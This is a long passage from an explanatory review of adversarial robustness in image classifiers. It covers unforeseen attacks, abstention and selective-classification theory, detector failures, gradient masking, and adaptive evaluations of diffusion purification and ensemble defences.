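Adversarial training helps against unforeseen attacks, raising the ResNet-50 average from 1.6% to as much as 13.9%. But DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images without adversarial training, had the highest average of all. ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to small ℓ∞ changes but still did better on these attacks than both adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks.

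The averages overstate robustness because a real attacker does not pick a method at random. An attacker who can choose among all eight does at least as well as the most damaging method alone, so the last column is an upper limit on accuracy against such an attacker. For ConvNeXt-base, which withstood the ℓ∞ attack on 58.0% of the images, the limit is 2.5%.

The exact percentages depend on how strong the researchers made each attack, and newer networks may do better. Theory offers little help in predicting which attacks a given defence will withstand. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes a partial result that uses limits on how fast a network's output can change to explain why a training penalty helps against unforeseen attacks. A stronger penalty improved this robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

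### Answers that should change but do not

Most adversarial examples exploit classifiers that are too sensitive, so the answer changes even though the content of the picture stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) deals with the opposite mistake, in which a small change alters the true class of the picture but the classifier keeps its old answer.

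The standard robustness test can require a classifier to make a confident mistake. Suppose the norm ball around a picture of a bird contains another picture that every judge calls a bicycle. To count as robust on the first picture, the classifier must answer "bird" everywhere in the ball, including on the picture of the bicycle. A certificate for this ball would therefore prove that the classifier mislabels the bicycle.

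For example, a white digit 1 on a black background might be two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel sideways turns 20 pixels white and 20 black. This change has an ℓ₂ length of √40, or about 6.3, and the digit is still a 1. Adding a bar of nine white pixels at the top is a change of length only 3, but many people would now read the digit as a 7. A budget large enough to cover the shift would also require the classifier to call the 7 a 1, so any budget that excludes the 7 must leave out the shift too.

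Designers can't cover all recognisable pictures just by enlarging the budget. Pixel distance does not match differences in meaning, so a larger budget allows pictures of other classes long before it includes every harmless change. Adversarial training makes this worse, because it gives every picture within the budget the original label and so teaches the network to ignore changes that matter to people.

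Bartoldson and colleagues found that the standard CIFAR-10 budget is already large enough to change what some pictures show. But their labellers saw only images that the network got wrong according to the original label. The researchers therefore could not find images on which people changed their answer and the network did not, and they give no estimate of how common this mistake is.

The problem is probably small for larger photographs at the usual budgets, because people in Veerabadran and colleagues' study made few labelling errors even when the changes were larger. Too much sensitivity will probably remain the more common fault in networks trained at 4/255 on ImageNet.

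### The range of images that a network accepts

All these results compare a classifier's answers on images that somebody has deliberately altered. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead asked how large a set of images a network accepts as, say, a cat. For each class c, they studied the set of all images that the network assigns to it with high confidence:

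{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, their program starts with random static and repeatedly changes the pixel values to raise the network's confidence in c until it passes 90%. The researchers then used two measures to estimate the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary.

The participation ratio uses the variance λ of the images along each of their main directions of variation:

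(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

The ratio is D if the images vary equally in all D directions and 1 if they vary in only one. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbours estimate uses distances instead. For each image, the program divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds μ for a fraction of about μ⁻ᵈ of the points. For example, about 83% of points have a ratio above 1.1 in 2 dimensions, but only about 15% do in 20 dimensions. In very high dimensions, an accurate estimate would need an enormous number of samples. With fewer, the estimate comes out too low, so the researchers treat it as a lower limit.

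| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbours estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Images that the most robust networks assign to one class | about 250 | about 150 |

The standard network labelled 94.78% of clean images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network accepts exponentially more images as cats than people do.

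They argue that this also explains small adversarial changes. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, then a picture of a dog is never far from it. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is an average radius of the ellipsoid. In the first term, each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6. The second term covers the remaining directions and includes only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

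For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, while two random points in the cube have an expected squared distance of 512. The ellipsoid is therefore almost as far away as another random point. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but in both cases the distance falls as the ellipsoid gains dimensions.

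Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for that. The squared distance from random static to the manifold also grew as the dimension fell, from close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern in a check on one class. The relation between robustness and dimension also appeared on ImageNet.

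For most networks and classes, the sampled images looked like static. A few were recognisable, such as a horse, a dog and a deer from a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. These came from the classes with the fewest dimensions.

The researchers also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP scores the similarity between an image and a text, and the researchers collected images that scored at least 0.6. Photographs usually score only about 0.3 against a simple description of what they show. The participation ratio was over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a meaningless string of letters. Training on captions therefore does not remove the problem, although the 0.6 threshold excludes nearly all ordinary photographs and may not reflect how CLIP classifies them.

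These correlations do not prove that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because adversarial training might reduce both separately. The choice of a 90% threshold also affects the comparison, because robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% confidence even to test photographs that they label correctly. Halving all of a network's scores before the softmax step would lower its confidence and shrink the set of images above 90%, but no label would change, so robust accuracy would stay the same. A better test would reduce the dimension without adversarial training and then measure whether robustness improves.

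The two predictions also overlap, because a short distance to the set helps to produce a high measured dimension. The sampling program starts from static, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as it reaches the set. If the set is close, the program barely changes the static, so the samples keep nearly all of the static's dimensions.

The figure for people is too low as well, because it comes from natural photographs. People also recognise cats in drawings, in strange colours and under faint noise, so the set of images they would call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs. The gap between networks and people is probably still huge, because people would not call pure static a cat.

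People don't assign static to any class, so the study matters for unrestricted attacks only if the networks' oversized classes also come close to the drawings, renderings and distorted pictures that people do recognise. This seems likely for standard networks, whose classes extend almost everywhere, but the researchers measured distances only from static and photographs.

### Impossibility results and human vision

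Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues cite *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and others, 2018), which attributes them to the dimension of the data, and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and others, 2020), which attributes them to the dimension of the space around the data. Other papers start from the fact that a classifier makes some errors.

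Such arguments rely on an effect called concentration of measure. Suppose that images were points from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and that a classifier mislabelled 1% of them. Whatever the shape of the region where it fails, at least half of all points would lie within 2.33 of that region, which is very close given that two random points are typically about 78 apart. A designer would have to make errors extremely rare to push them farther away.

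Natural images are not spread out in this way. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions, so a theorem about points that fill the whole space may have little bearing on them. Tramèr and Boneh have the same reservation about their own proofs and others'. They suspect that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that resemble the simple distributions in the theorems. A network that learned something else might not be vulnerable.

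Human vision is a further reason to doubt that the results are final. If every classifier had to fail on slightly altered photographs, people would fail too, but the small changes that fool networks rarely alter what people say a picture shows. On unambiguous images, a panel of human judges makes no mistakes by definition, so the theorem does not imply that there are errors nearby. The panel is therefore an example, though one made up of people, of how a robust classifier is possible in principle.

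The comparison with people has limits. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so experimenters have to design their images on networks and hope they transfer to people. A direct attack on human vision might work much better. The robustness of human vision also does not show that current training methods can produce an equally robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling estimate suggests that the method they studied would need far too much compute to do so, even for a single small perturbation budget.

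## Abstaining instead of answering wrongly

No known training method produces a classifier that labels every recognisable picture correctly. However, a classifier has an easier task if it can decline to answer.

### Why the target is "no confident mistakes"

Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between abstaining and answering wrongly with a home assistant that has misheard the recipient of a private message. If the assistant is unsure of the name, it can ask its owner to confirm, but if it is confident, it sends the message to the wrong person.

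A classifier also cannot always be right on arbitrary inputs, for two reasons given in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). First, the training data may not determine the label of an input that is far from every example. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019, for instance, had no examples of the damage that COVID-19 causes. Second, if the classifier makes even one error, an attacker who finds it can submit the same input repeatedly and push the error rate as high as they like.

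### Coverage and selective error

Researchers call a classifier that may abstain a selective classifier. It consists of an ordinary classifier h and a rule g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers on x and 0 if it abstains. On n test images with correct labels yᵢ, its performance has two measures:

coverage = (1/n) · Σ g(xᵢ)

selective error = (number of wrong answers) / (number of answers)

The simplest rule answers only when the confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the selective error too.

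The idea of abstaining goes back to Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters. Some later methods assign a penalty to each refusal, but *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) notes that this penalty is often hard to specify. The usual alternative is to plot error against coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains, a designer can fix the highest acceptable error and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error.

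Abstaining works well on ordinary images. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, guaranteed an error of 2% on ImageNet with 99.9% probability while answering on almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. But such a guarantee covers only the average error over images from one source, and an attacker's images don't come from that source.

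### An example with 1,000 clean images

Suppose a test has 1,000 clean images of birds and bicycles and requires 80% coverage, the level Brown and colleagues chose for their contest. Attackers then submit 10,000 more images. All 11,000 images are unambiguous.

| Classifier | Clean images | Attackers' images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 right, 200 refused | All refused | Passes |
| B | 990 right, 10 refused | 9,999 right, 1 wrong | Fails: one confident mistake |
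| C | 700 right, 300 refused | All refused | Fails: coverage of 70% |
| D | 999 right, 1 wrong | All refused | Fails: one confident mistake |

Classifier B recognises far more pictures than A and would be better for sorting holiday photographs. It still fails the test, because a system passes only if nobody can make it confidently wrong. Classifier A may refuse any 200 clean images, for any reason.

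The rules allow a classifier to refuse every attacked image because a refusal gives the attacker no wrong label to exploit. The coverage requirement prevents a classifier from passing by refusing everything. It applies only to clean images, because a classifier that also had to answer on most attacked images would again have to label arbitrary pictures.

Nobody tells the classifier which images come from an attacker, though, and an attacker may submit an ordinary photograph. Classifier A's 800 correct answers are weak evidence that no such photograph would fool it. If it were wrong on 0.37% of the clean images it answers, it would still get 800 in a row right about 5% of the time.

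### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a selective classifier can limit both wrong answers and needless refusals, whatever inputs the attacker chooses. Their setting has four stages:

1. The learner receives n labelled training examples from a distribution P and trains a classifier h on them.
2. Nature draws n new test examples from P.
3. The attacker, who knows h, the data and the learner's code, replaces any number of the test examples with arbitrary inputs.
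4. The learner sees the whole altered test set, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

There are two labels, and the same rule f determines the correct label in training and in testing. The learner is also given a class C of classifiers that contains f. The result depends on the size of C, measured by its VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with p input values, d is p + 1.

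With probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong answers make up at most a share ε\* of the altered test set, and the learner's rule refuses at most a share ε\* of the original test examples, where

ε\* = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

The second bound covers only examples that the attacker has not tampered with. Limiting refusals of the attacker's inputs would not be useful, because the right response may be to refuse them all.

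The learner's algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the training data leave the label open:

1. It searches C for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, it refuses every input on which c and h differ, and searches again.
3. Otherwise it stops and answers the remaining inputs with h.

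The true rule f is in C and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never refuses training examples, so it seldom refuses new examples from P, which resemble them.

The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because a repeated error looks normal until many copies appear together. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. They tested *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), a network that learns when to abstain but does not use the test set as a whole. Its error rate was 0.02% on clean letters and 76.78% on the attacked set. Half of that set was clean,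 so the second figure probably refers to the attacker's half alone. A simple version of the new method, which trained a second model to tell training images from test images, kept both errors and needless refusals low.

### What the guarantee costs

When training and test data come from the same distribution, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. With arbitrary test inputs, it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of d/n, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do better, and that learning requires many test inputs as well as many training examples.

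These numbers become very large for images. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 input values and a VC dimension of 3,073. With 50,000 training images, ε\* is about 1.4, which guarantees nothing because a share cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 1% would take about two billion labelled images and as many test inputs. Linear classifiers are also poor at recognising objects, so the assumption that C contains the true rule would fail. If the best classifier in C is wrong 1% of the time, no learner can guarantee that errors and needless refusals both stay below about 3.5%.

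The guarantee is also weaker than the target in the bird-or-bicycle example. An ε\* of 1% allows one wrong answer in every hundred test inputs, but a single wrong answer would break classifier A. Early theorists studied learners that must never answer wrongly. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that such learners need exponentially many examples for classes as simple as rectangles, even without an attacker.

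### Later theory

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best classifier in C for any labelled data, which can be very hard to compute. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a less demanding subroutine is enough. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete efficient algorithms for some basic classes, such as half-spaces (linear classifiers). *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that imitate a sequence of actions and must decide when to stop.

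Many systems cannot wait for a whole test set, so *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time over T rounds. In each round the attacker may insert any input, and the learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only if the input was clean.

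The results depend heavily on whether the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. If it does, an algorithm by Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, makes at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes and is expected to refuse no more than two clean inputs. For a million rounds and a VC dimension of 1, that is at most 48 mistakes. For the linear classifier on CIFAR-sized pictures, the limit is about 148,000.

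Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that if the learner does not know the clean distribution, mistakes and needless refusals together must grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026) found the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, with errors growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), the best possible rate. Both results assume that the attacker fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. Similar guarantees against an attacker who reacts to the learner exist only for classes with additional structure, including linear classifiers.

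Yu and Blanchard prove that, for one simple class, every learner has some attacker against which either its expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least 1/32 or it refuses at least T/2 clean inputs. Keeping the risk of any mistake close to zero over a million rounds may therefore require refusing half a million clean inputs.

This bound applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge of the clean data, so it does not rule out a good classifier trained beforehand on trusted photographs. The positive results also concern settings far from those of deep image models. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class of limited size, and most assume that someone reveals the correct label after every input. Some of the algorithms are also impractical. Edelman and Goel point out that Goel and colleagues' algorithm makes queries about the clean distribution, and that answering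 them naively would take a number of samples exponential in d. Edelman and Goel's own result for half-spaces covers only points in a plane.

### Ten detectors that failed

Designers have tried adding a detector that recognises and refuses attacked images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

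One of these detectors was a second network trained to tell attacked images from natural ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of images from an attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier's scores Z₁ to Z_N for the N ordinary labels with the detector's score D, which is positive when the detector raises an alarm. They gave the label "attacked" the score

Z_attacked = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

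If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, "attacked" scores 12, so the system returns it. If D is −0.2, "attacked" scores 8 and the system returns the ordinary label. So an attack that makes the combined system return a chosen ordinary label has fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ₂ change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network many times with random parts switched off and refused to classify an image if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many of the randomised networks at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but people still could not see them.

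A detector can also fail by refusing too many clean images. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on attacked images caught 70% of attacks only when they also wrongly flagged 40% of natural images, even when the attacker did not know about the detectors. A classifier with such a detector would answer on only about 60% of clean images and miss the 80% requirement.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

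Detection might seem easier than classification, because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Call a selective classifier a robust detector on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

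1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, it returns that label.
2. If the detector refuses, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and returns that label.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

This classifier is correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. Every image x′ in its search is within ε/2 of x̂, so x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. The search always finds an image that the detector labels, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it correctly. A detector robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier robust at 4/255 on the same share of images.

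The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on real networks, but it is useful for checking published claims. One detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ distance of 2.9. If so, it could be turned into a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best at the time. Another detector was supposedly robust to changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another.

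A slow classifier that beats the records may be possible, but Tramèr argues that it would be surprising, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power, and the construction uses no extra data. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which is a simpler explanation for their results.

Abstaining can double the distance over which a classifier is robust. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it refuses to answer whenever some image within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. However, the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Certified defences on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, with the best classifier reaching a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector reaching 37% at 8/255.

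The reduction also applies to part of the unrestricted problem. Suppose a classifier makes no confident mistakes and correctly labels 80% of clean bird and bicycle photographs, and that changes of up to eight brightness steps leave these photographs unambiguous. It is then a robust detector at 8/255 on those photographs, and Tramèr's construction gives a classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. The ImageNet record at 4/255 is about 62%, though 80% may be achievable here because telling birds from bicycles is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. Allowing abstention therefore does not remove the problem of small perturbations.

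The theorem gives no such link for drawings, renderings and other pictures far from any clean photograph, so refusing them could be much easier than labelling them. It applies only to distance measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two pictures is never greater than the total distance through a third. Tramèr notes that even the usual measure of a patch's size lacks this property.

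### When the attacker wants a refusal

A practical objection is that an attacker who can force the classifier to abstain has disabled it. The guarantees in this area don't prevent this, because they limit abstentions only on inputs the attacker hasn't altered.

Defenders reply that a refusal is often a milder failure than a wrong answer. The operator can see a refusal and respond to it, whereas a confident wrong label may go unnoticed. Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could trigger a cautious default in content moderation, or a human review in medicine. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next. If it abstains, it only has to wait for the answer.

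When a classifier refuses to label an image, the severity of the failure depends on what happens next. Goel and colleagues propose that a self-driving car hand control to the driver when it meets unfamiliar conditions, but this helps only if the driver is paying attention and has time to react. In content moderation, a refusal lets a spammer's image through if the platform publishes unlabelled images by default, but the spammer gains nothing if the platform holds them back.

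Human review also has limited capacity. A platform with a million ordinary uploads a day and 80% coverage would send 200,000 images a day to its reviewers even without an attack. At ten seconds per image, that is about 556 hours of review a day. An attacker could add to the queue by uploading images designed to make the classifier abstain.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a selective classifier could abstain more often for people from groups that are rare in its training data, and could give designers an excuse not to collect better data. They advise against using their method to classify gender from photographs of faces, a task on which commercial systems had been highly inaccurate for people with dark skin.

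## Defences against attacks not known in advance

When an attacker may use any recognisable picture, a defender cannot train on every method of making one. Several teams have therefore proposed defences meant to work against attacks not known in advance. Most looked strong in their designers' own tests but much weaker after other researchers attacked them.

### Training against a learned measure of visible change

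Ordinary adversarial training limits the attacker by pixel distance, which disagrees with human judgement about blurring, shifts and warps. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited the attacker by LPIPS instead, the automatic estimate of how different two pictures look. To compute it, a program runs both pictures through a neural network and collects the signals inside the network's layers, suitably rescaled, into one long list φ(x) for each picture. The LPIPS distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

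d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The rest works as in ordinary adversarial training, with an LPIPS limit ε in place of the pixel budget. The search for the worst picture is harder, because a neural network now defines the edge of the permitted region. One of the team's attacks therefore replaces the edge with a penalty and maximises

max over i ≠ y of (zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′)) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

Here z_y is the classifier's score for the correct label and zᵢ is its score for another label. The first part grows as the highest score for a wrong label rises above the score for the correct one. The second part is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The program adjusts the weight λ until the picture it finds lies within the limit.

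The team tested the trained network on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in training: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ₂ changes, warps, colour changes and changes to the JPEG version of an image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five.

| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks together |
|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ₂ | 12.3% |
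| Adversarial, LPIPS | 32.5% |

This is a large gain, but the classifier still misclassified two thirds of the images. The five attacks also do not cover every change the LPIPS limit allows. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

Laidlaw and colleagues aimed to defend against every change that a person would overlook, not against an unrestricted attacker. They checked with online workers that LPIPS tracks what people notice across seven kinds of change. A visible sticker, a green lizard turned red and a picture made from scratch are all outside this target. Raising the LPIPS limit to include them would bring back the problem that larger changes can make an image's original label wrong.

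Larger comparisons have found less resistance to several attacks at once. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises one that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. Such a figure depends heavily on how strong the researchers made each attack, and Talluri is an independent researcher promoting his own testing tool.

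### How a defence hides its gradients

White-box attacks usually follow the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient vanish or point in a useless direction, the attack fails even though adversarial images exist near the original. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before the classifier sees it. A value of 0.48 becomes 0, and so does 0.481, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who adds 0.03 moves the value to 0.51, which rounds to 1. The defence has turned a tiny change into the largest possible one, yet the classifier appears robust when tested with a standard attack like PGD.

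Attackers can get around the rounding with a simple method called BPDA. They apply the rounding when they compute the classifier's answer, but treat it as leaving each value unchanged when they compute the gradient.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* distinguishes three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

- It includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
- It changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
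- It passes the image through a long chain of network evaluations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. In their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they also explain that a proper test requires an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, using everything known about it and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack.

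The paper also recommends scoring a classifier on each image against the attack that works best on that image. If one attack fools a classifier on half the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half, its robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

Researchers have compiled a checklist of five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack that works better than a many-step one. A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that designers had begun to treat passing the checklist as proof that gradients are not masked, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

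### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, tries to clean a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it:

1. The program adds random noise, enough to drown out small adversarial changes.
2. A diffusion model removes the noise step by step.
3. The classifier labels the result.

No step in this defence depends on a particular attack. The diffusion model has learned what natural photographs look like, so it should bring any slightly altered picture closer to a natural one again.

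A related design has no separate classifier. A generative model estimates how probable the picture x would be if it showed class y, and Bayes' rule turns these estimates into confidences:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ p(x | c) · p(c)

The sum runs over all classes c. When a diffusion model supplies the estimates, an attacker has to compute through that model for each class to get the gradient, so tests of this design can go wrong in much the same way as tests of purification.

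Purification combines randomness with a long chain of steps. Storing the whole calculation for the gradient took more memory than early testers had, so they used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) pointed out that most papers on purification treated BPDA as the strongest available attack, and that nobody had thoroughly compared attacks using the full gradient. Later that year, *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack that processes the chain in segments and beat earlier adaptive attacks by a wide margin. (It has no connection with the image-making attack of the same name.)

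*ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate steps as needed during the attack, and averaged the gradient over many random runs. Robust accuracy on samples of 512 CIFAR-10 images ranged from about 31% to 46%, depending on the number and type of denoising steps.

Randomness also misled testers in a simpler way. Many evaluations ran the purifier once on each attacked image and counted the answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this ignores an attacker who submits the same image again. If an image fools the system on 20% of independent runs, a single run will usually suggest that the defence works. An attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability

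1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

For a system that should never make a confident mistake, the second figure is the relevant one.

Averaging the gradient over random runs can also fail, because gradients from different runs may point in opposite directions and cancel out. Wang and colleagues' attack instead concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute the idea behind purification. They prove that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly acts on the diffusion model, which then produces pictures that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute purification's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and single-run tests, and the conference version of *DiffBreak* concludes that the defence "collapses" once a tester corrects for randomness and repeated submission. By Talluri's account, the defence fails even with a majority vote over many purified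 copies.

The team also built an attack that makes broad, smooth changes and uses LPIPS to keep them hard to notice. A denoiser removes fine grain well but tends to leave these changes in place, because natural photographs are full of smooth variation. *TARO* (2026) repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step denoiser. The test used only 64 images, so the true accuracy could be as high as a few per cent.

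ADBM's much higher figures were measured against PGD attacks. Purification may therefore give some protection against small pixel changes but fail completely against a less restricted attacker.

### Combining several resolutions and layers

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence loosely inspired by human vision. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts.

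First, the program makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each, enlarges them to the original size and gives the stack to the network. Second, it attaches a small classifier to each of several network layers to produce separate scores. Third, it combines these scores by a rule called CrossMax, which should keep one layer's badly wrong scores from determining the answer.

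Suppose that three layers score an image of a bird as follows:

| Layer | Bird | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 (fooled) | 1 | 9 |

The average score is 3.3 for "bird" and 4.3 for "bicycle", so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from its row, which leaves (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−8, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which is zero for both columns here. Finally, it takes a middling value from each column. Here the second-highest value is 0 for "bird" and −2 for "bicycle", so the answer is "bird". The published code uses the third-highest value from a larger number of layers.

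The same rule hides information from an attacker. In the example, raising layer 1's "bicycle" score from 2 to 2.5 doesn't change the result, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that the change is in the right direction.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, with a fraction of the computation that randomized smoothing needs. As evidence beyond the accuracy figures, they started from a blank image and changed it to raise the network's score for "cat", and cat-like features appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, and an attack that can produce such features seems to have a usable gradient.

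Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the designers' published code, which gave somewhat lower figures on CIFAR-10. They then built up an attack in stages, keeping every version within the standard budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the image | 32.6% | 22.2% |
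| Also averaging the gradient over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

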